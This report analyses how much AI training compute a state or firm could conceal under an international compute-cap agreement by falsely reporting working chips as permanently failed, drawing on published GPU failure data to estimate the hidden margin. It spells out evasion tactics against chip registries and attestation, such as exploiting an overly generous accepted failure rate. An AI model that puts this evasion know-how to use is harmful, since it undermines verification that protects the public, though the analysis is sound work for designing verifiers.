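# How much AI compute an evader could hide within normal hardware failure rates

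## What does it mean to hide AI compute among failed chips?

Training an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of computation ("compute"), nearly all of it done on specialised chips that a handful of companies make. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore cap the compute anyone may use to train a system, and enforce the cap by tracking the chips. Every chip would go on a list, and in some versions each chip would also send a regular signal so that outsiders could confirm it is where it should be.

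Suppose a listed chip that reported from a known data centre yesterday sends no report today, and the operator says it has failed. That may well be true, because chips under constant heavy load do fail, and a large fleet loses some every year. But the chip may instead be working in another building, helping to train a system that the agreement forbids, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

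An operator with 100,000 AI chips might report thousands of failures in a year without surprising anybody, and some of the chips reported dead could still be running. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much forbidden training those chips could do, so it has to be calculated from stated inputs: how many chips drop out, for how long, and how many would have failed anyway. The conversions and worked examples below are calculations of this kind, and no source confirms their results.

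### Chips, registry, attestation

An AI chip here means a data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes its definition from US export controls, which classify chips by total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets them for data centres. The definition excludes most gaming cards and ordinary processors. The chips it covers are expensive, and they are easy to trace at the source because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

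The chip registry is the list of monitored chips, with their owners and status. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how it might be filled. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to its final owner, and the chip's unique number would then be entered in a shared directory under the owner's name. The directory would have to stay current as owners resell or damage chips. An evader could exploit the damage entries, because once a chip is listed as damaged, no one expects further reports from it.

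In attestation, a chip reports its identity and state in a message signed with a cryptographic key that only that chip should hold, so the recipient can check who sent it. Shavit doubts that such reports alone would restrain a determined state with unlimited physical access to its own chips, and therefore adds physical inspections. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are similarly wary of the security features in today's chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But the strength of the signature hardly matters if an evader reports working chips as failed, because those chips then send no messages to check.

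### The covert adversary

Both works borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state or firm whose chips are monitored and which must show that it complies with the agreement. The verifier is the state or body that checks this. They might be a company and its own government, or two rival states. An evader is a prover that breaks the agreement while trying to look compliant.

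Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain from cheating but cheats only if it can still appear honest. Under this assumption, the evader takes as many chips as it can explain away and no more, so the quantity to estimate is the amount of diversion that would pass as normal. Real states may be less careful. Scher and Thiergart have in mind governments prepared to spend billions of dollars on evading verification, and a government that expected a decisive advantage might accept a fair chance of exposure. Such a government could take more chips than a covert adversary would, but its failure count would be more likely to raise suspicion.

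Refusing to take part in the checks would not ordinarily help a cheat. Shavit compares it to a firm refusing an audit, where the refusal is itself a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues point to the same presumption in nuclear non-proliferation. A broken chip is the exception, because it gives the prover an innocent reason for having nothing to show. Shavit addresses this problem in a footnote, writing that the verifier can open an investigation if a prover loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition. Shavit calls this scenario rare and does not specify how many chips count as "large". Steady losses that are each unremarkable would not obviously trigger such an investigation.

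### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator of a data centre records what its chips did and lets the verifier test those records. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips, which gives it 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares jobs that fill 700,000 of them, and the verifier confirms the declarations, perhaps by re-running samples of the work on a computer that both sides trust. That leaves 20,000 chip-hours unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs several hundred thousand, the operator has shown that it could not have completed one that month, though a patient evader could spread the run over a few years.

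Now suppose the operator reports that 50 of its 1,000 chips have failed. The monthly total drops by 36,000 chip-hours, and nobody asks how those hours were used, because failed chips do no work. If the 50 chips are in fact running somewhere, they still provide those hours of compute, but the records no longer include them.

Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on compute accounting, which requires the verifier to rule out both undeclared work on declared chips and hidden clusters of chips. A false failure report can involve either one. A supposedly failed chip that keeps computing in its usual rack without sending reports is doing undeclared work. If someone moves it out of the monitored system, it becomes part of a hidden cluster. To guard against hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose, among other things, a chain of custody from a chip's manufacture to its destruction,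 which random checks would verify. The prover would then have to show a dead chip as well as report it.

Papers on verification differ on how tight the accounting of chips must be. Scher and Thiergart write that governments can be confident if "nearly all" AI chips are accounted for and verifiably busy with something else. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on sampling and approximation may have difficulty telling a small violation from statistical noise. They accept this limit because their subject is large-scale use, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if an agreement keeps every newly made chip under control, the verifier needs to hunt for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, since no new ones can slip out afterwards. That follows only if chips already inside the system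 stay there, and an evader could remove some by falsely reporting them as failed. The paper assumes cameras, inspectors and sensors in every monitored facility, which would make this harder to do. An agreement that relies mainly on remote reports would have fewer safeguards against it.

### Disconnection, reset, withdrawal

A chip can drop out of sight in three ways, and they yield very different amounts of compute.

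In a short disconnection, the chip stays in its rack and only the reporting stops, because a cable, switch or server that carries the reports has failed. Reports resume after minutes or hours. The chip can keep computing in the meantime, and an honest operator would want it to. An evader can hide at most the computing done during that gap.

A reset with downtime interrupts the chip's work, or appears to. The chip crashes, or a technician takes its server out for repair, and it comes back hours or days later. A chip that is down computes nothing, so an evader gains only by claiming more downtime than occurred. Because the chip comes back, the verifier also gets another chance to examine it.

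A permanently withdrawn chip never reports again, so all its later use is hidden. Running it secretly for a year supplies as much compute as 8,760 one-hour disconnections. It can keep running the next year, alongside any chips the evader withdraws then.

The permanent failure rate is the share of chips that leave service for good in a year, and the accepted rate is the permanent failure rate that the verifier treats as normal for a particular fleet. The hidden margin is the compute that an evader can divert while its reported failures still look normal. Part of this margin exists because the verifier doesn't know the fleet's true failure rate. If the true rate is below the accepted rate, the evader can report working chips as failed to make up the difference, which is called the base-rate gap. The rest comes from random scatter, the year-to-year variation in failures that would remain even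 if everybody knew the true rate. A verifier that flagged every small excess over the average would accuse an honest operator about every other year.

### From chips to FLOP

Limits on AI training are usually stated in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a training run performs. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that they appear here in short form, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

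This report's main example is a fleet of 100,000 registered H100 chips with an accepted permanent failure rate of 9% a year, so the verifier expects about 9,000 dead chips a year, or 25 a day. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest product, but proposals still measure compute in "H100-equivalents", and a newer chip counts as several H100s.

An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No real training run gets that much out of it, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, one chip working for one year gives

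1e15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.26e22 FLOP.

This quantity is a chip-year, and everything that follows uses it as the unit. The example fleet produces 100,000 chip-years annually, or about 1.26e27 FLOP. The 20,000 unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example equal a little over two chip-years, or 2.9e22 FLOP.

The 40% utilization figure is the weakest assumption in the conversion. Shavit assumes 100% in order to be sure of catching violators. A chip-year then provides two and a half times as much compute, about 3.2e22 FLOP, and an evader needs only two fifths as many chips for the same run. An evader with a makeshift cluster, however, might well fall short of 40%.

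### How much would be enough?

Whether a given number of missing chips matters depends on the agreement's limit, and proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 1e22. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives an example with a limit of 1e27 FLOP and registration of runs above 1e25. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate these figures alongside two other 2025 proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues). The chip-years and fleet shares below use the conversion above.

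| Proposal | Training prohibited above | In H100 chip-years | Share of the example fleet's yearly output | Licence, registration or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1e24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08% | 1e22 FLOP (0.8 chip-years) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1e25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8% | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 1e27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79% | 1e25 FLOP (790 chip-years) |
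| Aguirre | 1e27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79% | 1e25 FLOP (790 chip-years) |

To reach the lowest limit, an evader would need to pass off 79 working chips as dead and run them for a year. That is fewer than one in a hundred of the 9,000 failures accepted each year. Reaching a limit of 1e25 would take 790 chips, or about one in eleven of the accepted failures. An evader could not reach a limit of 1e27 with this fleet within a year, because the operator would have to report four in five of its chips as dead.

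How reassuring that is depends on the size of the fleet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Not all of them are H100s, but 79,000 chips would be only 0.4% of that total, and a state that is responsible for all the firms on its territory could control a substantial part of it.

The lowest limit would cover a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at roughly 4e24 FLOP, or some 320 chip-years. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that pace, training that takes 79 chip-years now would take 26 a year later and about 9 the year after, which is one reason they also want to restrict research into better methods. An amount of hidden compute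 that a verifier could tolerate at the start of an agreement might be too much two years later.

Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 1e22 FLOP and about five years to reach the prohibition at 1e24. This limit is by far the strictest standard for judging failure reports, because at its accepted failure rate the example fleet reports 16 dead chips about every 16 hours.

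## How often do AI chips fail, and how long do they stay out of sight?

The 9% accepted rate in the example fleet is based on a count of the faults that stopped a single training run, Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3. A fault can stop a run without permanently disabling a chip. Most published reliability studies also count faults that stop jobs, because they were meant to measure how often expensive jobs crash. A verifier needs to know how many chips leave the fleet permanently and how many are silent on an ordinary day.

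### From an error to a lost chip

A memory fault in an H100 can pass through four stages, and people use the word "failure" for any of them. First, the chip's checking circuits detect corrupted data that they can't correct, and the driver software logs an error. The program using that memory then usually crashes, which is a job interruption. Next, staff take the server out of use and reset the chip so that a spare row of memory can replace the damaged one. The fleet loses the chip permanently only at the fourth stage, when staff replace it because the spare rows have run out or the fault keeps returning.

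*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports errors and chip replacements on the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer. It covers 895 days for Delta's 448 A100s (Nvidia's generation before the H100) and 146 days for its 608 H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, or about 13.5 per chip per year, and staff replaced four that no longer started up. The H100s logged 1,821 errors, or about 7.5 per chip per year, and staff replaced two after memory faults.

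There was one replacement for every 3,700 errors on the A100s and one for every 910 on the H100s. Many of the errors may not have come from broken hardware. About 60% of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors were in a class that includes invalid memory accesses, which a bug in a user's program can cause. Even serious memory faults seldom led to a replacement. The H100s had 24 of them, and in 16 cases a spare row of memory took over.

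The annual replacement rate was about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. Both rates are based on very few replacements, so the standard 95% intervals are wide, from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s.

Conditions at Delta are also fairly mild. Its liquid-cooled processors ran at around 40°C and were busy only about half the time. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same study, adds that the study's H100s sit in modules that combine them with a general-purpose processor, and that standalone H100s may behave differently. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which covers 10,693 chips of the A100's generation at three supercomputers, warns more generally that one site's hardware and workload can bias the results.

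### Where the 9% comes from

The Llama 3 run worked its chips much harder. It used 16,384 H100s, and Meta described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). According to a news account of that paper, 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, a 54-day stretch of training had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs (the AI chips themselves) caused 148 of these, and faults in the chips' built-in memory caused another 72. The calculation then goes as follows:

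148 + 72 = 220 interruptions from chip faults

220 ÷ 16,384 chips ≈ 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1% a year

The counts are a little uncertain. 3DTested gives the 148 GPU faults as 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, there were 126 such faults, and the annual rate falls to 8.2%. 3DTested also attributes 58.7% of the interruptions to GPU problems of all kinds, which would raise the rate to about 10%. The annual rate is therefore between 8% and 10% with any of these figures.

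The meaning of the result is less certain, because the calculation treats every interruption as the permanent failure of a different chip. A single bad chip can interrupt a run several times, and a chip with a memory fault may work again after a reset. The 148 GPU faults also include failures of NVLink, the connection between chips in a server, and a loose connector can cause those even when the chips are sound.

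The permanent failure rate is 9.1% multiplied by the share of interruptions after which the chip never returned. There seems to be no public figure for that share. If half the chips never returned, the permanent rate would be about 4.5%. If one in ten never returned, it would be 0.9%, close to the rate for Delta's H100s. On Delta, two replacements followed 24 serious memory faults. At that ratio, Meta would have replaced six chips after the 72 memory interruptions in the Llama 3 run.

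The count of 220 also leaves out chips that died while idle or that staff removed during planned maintenance. But these omissions would have to be large to offset the overcount, so 9% is best read as a ceiling for a fleet like Meta's.

### Two research clusters and a Blackwell fleet

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) studied a longer period at Meta in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. They analysed 11 months of work on two clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total, and counted a failure when a large job ended because a server dropped out, or crashed within minutes of a serious warning from a hardware check. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days (one server running for one day) and the smaller had 2.34.

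Staff also replaced chips about three times as often on the larger cluster, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that its workloads put more strain on them. They give only this ratio, not the number of replacements. A count covering 24,000 chips over 11 months would have been far more useful to a verifier than the six replacements on Delta.

The failure rate on the larger cluster also ranged widely, from about 2.5 per 1,000 server-days in quiet periods to 17.5 at its peak. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up again in the summer of 2024. Some increases came from new hardware checks, which exposed faults that had probably already been there. An honest operator's reported failures could therefore rise several-fold within a year without any change in its chips.

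There is little public evidence on failures in Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-software company Lablup, covers 504 B200 chips in 63 servers that trained a Korean language model in late 2025. Lablup recorded 17 failure events over 55 days. Five were NVLink errors, and another five were problems, such as slow performance, that didn't fit the other categories. Counted by affected server, there were 21 failures, 13 of them in GPU hardware.

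Applying the method behind the 9% figure to those 13 hardware failures gives an annual loss of 17%. But the company describes replacing only one chip, or 1.3% a year, though it may have replaced others. Because that rate is based on a single event, its 95% interval is wide, from almost zero to about 7%.

The company's list of failures also shows that some servers returned to service after failing. The company could match ten of the hardware failures to a server and a time, and those ten involved only seven servers. One server failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November, so it must have returned to service at least twice.

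The table below converts these counts to a common scale. The annual figures are calculated from the published numbers, assuming eight chips per server for Meta's research clusters.

| Fleet | Period | Event | Events per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s (Cui and colleagues) | 895 days | Critical error | 1,350 |
| | | Chip replaced | 0.4 |
| 608 H100s (Cui and colleagues) | 146 days | Critical error | 750 |
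| | | Chip replaced | 0.8 |
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3, from 3DTested) | 54 days | Unexpected interruption | 17 |
| | | Interruption from a GPU or memory fault | 9 |
| About 16,000 A100s (Kokolis and colleagues) | 11 months | Interruption of a large job | 30 |
| About 8,000 A100s (Kokolis and colleagues) | 11 months | Interruption of a large job | 11 |
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 55 days | Failure event | 22 |
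| | | Chip replaced (at least) | 1.3 |

Interruption rates are fairly similar across three generations of chips, at 11 to 30 per 100 chips per year, even though the definitions differ. The known replacement rates are roughly a tenth of that or less.

### How long a chip is away

Outages on Delta ranged from minutes to nearly a day. After one memory fault on an H100, the server returned to service after a two-minute reboot. Another memory fault kept a server out for 19 hours, and a hung control processor on an A100 caused a 23-hour outage. Much of a long outage can be waiting time, because staff normally let the other jobs on a server finish before they restart it. The other chips on the server may therefore be computing, and could be reporting, for most of those hours.

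Cui and colleagues put the average time to restore a server at 0.3 hours. They estimate that a server was available 99.3% to 99.5% of the time, or down for seven to ten minutes a day. They base this estimate on error counts and repair times, and assume that every error takes the server down. Many errors don't, so a large number of trivial events probably lowers the 0.3-hour average.

The B200 figures instead measure how long training was stopped. The median was 1.9 hours in four cases where software restarted the job and 3.3 hours in 17 cases where people did. The longest stoppage lasted 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the long ones to failures at night or on weekends. The faulty server may have been out of service for longer, since the cluster had three spare servers that could take over. Some recoveries took hours because staff had replaced hardware without renewing the software licences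 tied to it, which kept the repaired servers from rejoining the pool.

None of these studies reports how long it takes for a chip removed for repair to be returned or replaced. This is a serious gap, because a few long repairs can greatly raise the average. If nine failures in ten take three hours to fix and the tenth takes 30 days, the average is more than three days.

### One fault, eight silent chips

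Each server in Meta's clusters and in the B200 fleet holds eight AI chips, which share a power supply, ordinary processors and a connection to the outside world. Staff usually repair the server as a unit.

On Meta's research clusters, software checks every server every five minutes. If it finds a serious fault, such as an unresponsive chip, it immediately removes the whole server from use and restarts the affected jobs elsewhere. The server stays out until it passes every check, even if seven of its eight chips are working normally.

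The example fleet would have 12,500 such servers. At the failure rates of Meta's two research clusters, 29 to 81 of them would drop out on an average day, taking 230 to 650 chips offline. The accepted rate allows for 25 dead chips a day. Even if all 25 were really dead, most of the chips that went offline on a given day would be healthy or repairable.

Server faults are often in parts other than the AI chips. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemon" servers, which kept crashing jobs even though they had passed routine checks. GPUs accounted for 28% of the faults, ordinary memory modules for 21%, and the internal connections between components for 15%. The rest were in network cards, power supplies and other parts.

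The number of chips that disappear together is also growing. Kokolis and colleagues expect staff to repair Nvidia's GB200 systems, which also belong to the Blackwell generation, by the rack rather than by the server. An NVL72 rack holds 72 chips. The B200 fleet used conventional eight-chip servers, so its figures don't show how often a whole rack goes down.

A network fault can stop a server from reporting without damaging anything inside it. Meta's servers use one network for control messages and stored data, and a second, much faster one for exchanging results between chips during training. Attestation reports would presumably use the first. If it failed, a server's eight chips would stop reporting but might keep computing for a while. A failure of the second would halt training, but all eight chips could still report.

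Failures of the physical network link seem to be a minor reason why chips lose contact. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), a survey of faults that leave working machines unreachable, cites data from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba showing that 0.057% of the links between its servers and the nearest network switch fail each month. If each server had one link, the example fleet would lose contact with about seven servers, or 57 chips, a month this way.

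Sometimes the operator doesn't know the cause either. On Meta's clusters, some servers stopped responding and no hardware check recorded a reason, probably because the checks run on the server itself. An honest operator could tell a verifier when such a server stopped responding but not why, at least until someone had examined it.

### Faults that tests don't find

Warranty returns could provide better numbers, because a manufacturer knows how many chips its customers send back and how many of those its engineers find nothing wrong with. But neither Nvidia nor the large cloud companies seem to publish these figures for AI chips.

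Indirect evidence suggests that "no fault found" is common enough to matter. Slightly more than 85% of Meta's lemon servers failed a closer test, so up to 15% passed despite having repeatedly crashed jobs. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied chips at the Chinese company ByteDance that produce wrong results without any error message. They write that hardware faults are "frequently indistinguishable from software anomalies" and that the standard test programs miss some defective chips. Borrill cites a count from the same company of 38,236 "explicit" failures and 5,948 "implicit" ones in three months. The implicit failures, which include jobs hanging or slowing down without a clear error, make up about one in seven of the total.

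Chips can also fail without the logged warnings an inspector might expect. The B200 that staff replaced had never produced a critical error code. Over 55 days its memory swapped out 254 damaged rows, at an accelerating pace, and the hardware corrected the fault each time. Then the server stopped recognising the chip. A verifier that required a history of critical errors before accepting a chip as dead would have rejected this one, and one that required a failed test would have rejected some of Meta's lemons.

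### Do AI chips last only one to three years?

The debate about AI companies' finances includes a much higher estimate of failures. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. If the chips physically wore out that fast, a fleet would lose at least a third of them every year, and 9% would be far too low.

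However, the evidence for physical wear is weak. It rests on an unnamed Google architect's remark that chips at 60–70% utilisation survive one to two years, or three at most. Much of the remaining argument is about obsolescence. Newer chips do several times as much work, so an old one may no longer be worth running. An accountant could reasonably write it off, but it still works, so a verifier would have to treat it as retired and potentially usable. Kshirsagar is mainly concerned with competition between AI companies, doesn't regard the rate of wear as the core issue, and invites corrections.

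Delta's A100s are a fair test of the architect's claim, since the study followed them for two and a half years. If the chips had failed at a steady rate, with half gone after two years, staff would have replaced about 257 of the 448, but they replaced only four. The chips were busy 51% of the time, somewhat less than the architect had in mind, but that can hardly explain a sixtyfold difference in replacements.

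The Llama 3 and B200 data can't show whether chips wear out after a few years, because chips that all failed in their third year would still look healthy over two months. There seems to be no public data on heavily used chips in their fourth or fifth year. If an agreement lasted that long, failures might rise as the chips it covered aged.

### A working range

For permanent failures, the low value is the replacement rate of Delta's A100s. The middle value combines Delta's H100s with the B200 fleet, which together had three known replacements in about 320 chip-years. That is just under 1% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.7%. A heavily used training fleet may well belong in the upper part of that interval. The high value is the 9% from the Llama 3 run, which is correct only if no interrupted chip returned to service.

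Nobody seems to have measured the share of chips that are silent at any moment, but it can be estimated by multiplying the rate at which servers drop out by the average time they stay away. The low value uses the rate from Meta's smaller research cluster and assumes that each server returns after 3.3 hours, the median for manual recovery in the B200 fleet. The middle value is the downtime that Cui and colleagues estimate for Delta's H100s. The high value uses the rate from Meta's larger research cluster and a guess of one week for the average absence. All three values cover servers that can't accept work. They include some servers that would keep reporting during a repair, and they leave out working servers that have only lost their connection.

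| Quantity | Value | In the example fleet | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent failures per year, low | 0.4% | 400 chips | Measured, from four replacements |
| Permanent failures per year, middle | 1% | 1,000 chips | Measured, from three replacements in two fleets |
| Permanent failures per year, high | 9% | 9,000 chips | Inferred from job interruptions |
| Silent at any moment, low | 0.03% | 30 chips | Inferred from interruption rate and recovery time |
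| Silent at any moment, middle | 0.7% | 700 chips | Inferred from error logs and repair times |
| Silent at any moment, high | 4.5% | 4,500 chips | Inferred, with an assumed absence of one week |

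## How much compute could leave as chips reported permanently failed?

At the accepted rate of 9%, an evader with the example fleet of 100,000 H100s could report 9,000 dead chips a year without attracting attention. Some of those reports would have to cover real failures, because chips that die stop sending attestations and the evader has to report them. If 6,000 chips really die during the year, the evader could report another 3,000 working chips as dead and use them secretly.

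As an equation,

reported failures = N × true rate + diverted chips

where N is the number of registered chips, the true rate is the share that really fails for good in a year, and the diverted chips are working ones that the evader reports as dead. The verifier expects N × accepted rate. The most an evader can divert without exceeding that number is therefore

diverted chips = N × (accepted rate − true rate).

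The difference in brackets is the base-rate gap. With an accepted rate of 9% and a true rate of 6%, the gap is three percentage points, or 3,000 chips a year. In a full year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 3.8e25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the 1e25 limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and about 4% of the 1e27 limit in the most permissive proposals. This central estimate for false reports of permanent failure is calculated from the stated inputs, not from any measurement of cheating.

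The equation applies to an agreement under which a failure report is enough to remove a chip from the count. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead counts a broken chip as working until the monitoring body has arranged to certify its destruction. Somebody then has to watch the destruction, since an evader could lie about that too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives false reports of melted chips as an example of how a state might divert chips.

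### Ceiling, gap and scatter

An evader could divert at most 9,000 chips a year, and only if almost none of its own chips failed. The A100s on the Delta supercomputer came close to that, with only 0.4% replaced per year. At that rate, 400 chips in the example fleet would fail permanently, and the evader could divert 8,600.

At the other extreme, the accepted rate might be exactly right, and the evader could then hide false reports only within the random variation in failures from year to year. If chips fail independently, the yearly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. The square root of 9,000 is about 95, so an honest operator would report between 8,905 and 9,095 failures in about two years out of three. An evader could add 95 false reports and look like an honest operator with slightly more failures than average.

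How much compute these numbers represent depends on when the chips leave. If the evader withdraws them evenly from January to December, the average chip works for six months of that year, so the chips yield half as much compute in the first year as in each later year.

| Where the margin comes from | True rate | Chips diverted in a year | FLOP in the first year | FLOP from the same chips in each later year |
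|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole accepted rate (ceiling) | Near 0% | 9,000 | 5.7e25 | 1.1e26 |
| Base-rate gap | 6% | 3,000 | 1.9e25 | 3.8e25 |
| Random scatter | 9% | 95 | 6.0e23 | 1.2e24 |

The gap is about 32 times as large as the scatter. But even the scatter matters under the strictest proposal, because 95 chips running for a full year would exceed its limit of 1e24 FLOP.

The square-root rule understates the variation when chips fail in groups. If every permanent loss took out a whole server of eight chips, the typical variation would be about 270 chips instead of 95. If every loss took out a rack of 72, it would be about 800. Even under these extreme assumptions, the variation is well below 3,000 chips.

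An evader can also see how many chips have actually failed before deciding how many false failures to add, an advantage the equation leaves out. If only 5,900 chips fail in a lucky year, it can divert 3,100 and still report 9,000.

### Why an accepted rate might be three points too high

Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* also projects the accepted rate of 9% a year from the Llama 3 run. That rate counts faults in the chips' memory as well as in the chips themselves. Without the memory faults, it is 6.1%. If a fleet's memory never failed permanently, a verifier using the combined figure would therefore accept a failure rate about three percentage points too high.

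That is one way to arrive at the central case, but 6% is probably still too high for the true rate of permanent failure, since some of the interrupted chips will have returned to service. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after hardware faults, cites two figures for how often training can resume on the same hardware. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Both figures cover failures of every kind, including software bugs, so they are only a rough guide to chip faults. If they applied to the Llama 3 faults, the 9% would fall to about 7% or 2.5%. The true rate would be lower still, since many of the remaining chips would need only a reset or a repair.

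*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous web page written to estimate how long chips would last in orbit, estimates that 2.5% to 6% of H100-class chips fail permanently each year, with a central estimate of 4%. It says that no source reports the rate directly. It bases its estimate partly on eight of Delta's 608 H100s, which had memory faults that the spare rows could not fix. It counts these as permanent failures, at a rate of 3.3% a year. But Delta's staff replaced only two of the H100s in that period, so most of the eight evidently stayed in use.

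The 4% deserves little weight as a measurement, but negotiators might still settle on it as a compromise. If they did, and the true rate were 1% (the middle of the range that the replacement counts support), the base-rate gap would again be three points. The central estimate of 3,000 chips therefore depends on that three-point gap, whether or not the verifier accepts 9%.

Negotiators could be wrong by more than that if they set the rate early and never updated it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Of the 678 interruptions the paper lists, 50 came from faulty chips and 155 from chip memory. Assuming eight chips per server, the method that gives an annual rate of 9% for Llama 3 gives 3.2% for this job. Nearly all of the improvement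 was in the chips themselves, where the annual rate fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, while the rate for memory faults fell only from 3.0% to 2.4%.

On these figures, a verifier that set the accepted rate at 9% after Llama 3 and never revised it would have left a gap of about 5,800 chips in the example fleet. But Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An isolated chip no longer interrupts training but may have left service for good, so permanent failures could have fallen by less than interruptions did.

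Other operators also report that failure rates fell as they gained experience. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips on which engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by working through recurring faults. Most of those failures can't have been permanent, since at 2% a day the whole cluster would have been gone within months. But if a verifier based its allowance for failures on a new cluster's first weeks, that allowance would probably be far too high a year later.

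A fleet's failure rate can also rise sharply over time. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 Nvidia chips of an older generation, one per server. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that it was expected to have one failure a day and at first had one a week. Failures increased from the middle of 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 servers a day. Investigators eventually traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the chip. Heat and age made the fault worse.

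Titan's projected annual failure rate was 2.0%, but the actual rate was 0.3% early on and 23% at its peak. A verifier that had accepted the projection would have allowed nearly two percentage points too many failures a year for the first two years. It would then have been far too strict, and at the peak an honest operator would have appeared to be cheating flagrantly.

The verifier would have had to raise the accepted rate, then lower it again after the repairs. By July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 of the chips. Zimmer and colleagues put failures at one a day among the replacements and five a day among the 9,188 older chips, or 3.8% and 20% a year. If Oak Ridge had been able to replace every card, an accepted rate of 23% would have been about 19 points too high for the repaired machine. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues count three rounds of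 rework on Titan's GPUs in nearly seven years.

Failure rates also depend on cooling and workload. Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets survived for three years, a failure rate of less than 1.7% a year. Kokolis and colleagues studied two Meta clusters whose failure rates differed by roughly a factor of three. If a verifier based its 9% on a heavily used cluster and the evader's chips failed a third as often, the evader could divert 6,000 chips.

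An operator that wanted a generous rate could easily find published numbers to support it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, or 24% to 60% a year, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. The figure covers hardware in general, and repaired machines come back, but an operator could still use it in a negotiation to argue that 9% is modest.

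Mistakes in the accepted failure rate probably won't cancel out. Honest operators will complain if the rate is too low, because they will keep exceeding it. Only the verifier has a reason to object if the rate is too high, and it can't tell when that is the case. An agreement that adjusted the rate only in response to complaints would therefore drift towards generous rates.

### Three years of false reports

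Diverted chips accumulate from year to year. If the operator buys a replacement for every chip it reports as dead, the registered fleet stays at 100,000, and the evader can divert another 3,000 chips in the second year while the first 3,000 keep running.

| Year | Hidden chips at the end of the year | Chip-years worked in the year | Total FLOP so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1.9e25 |
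| 2 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 7.6e25 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 7,500 | 1.7e26 |

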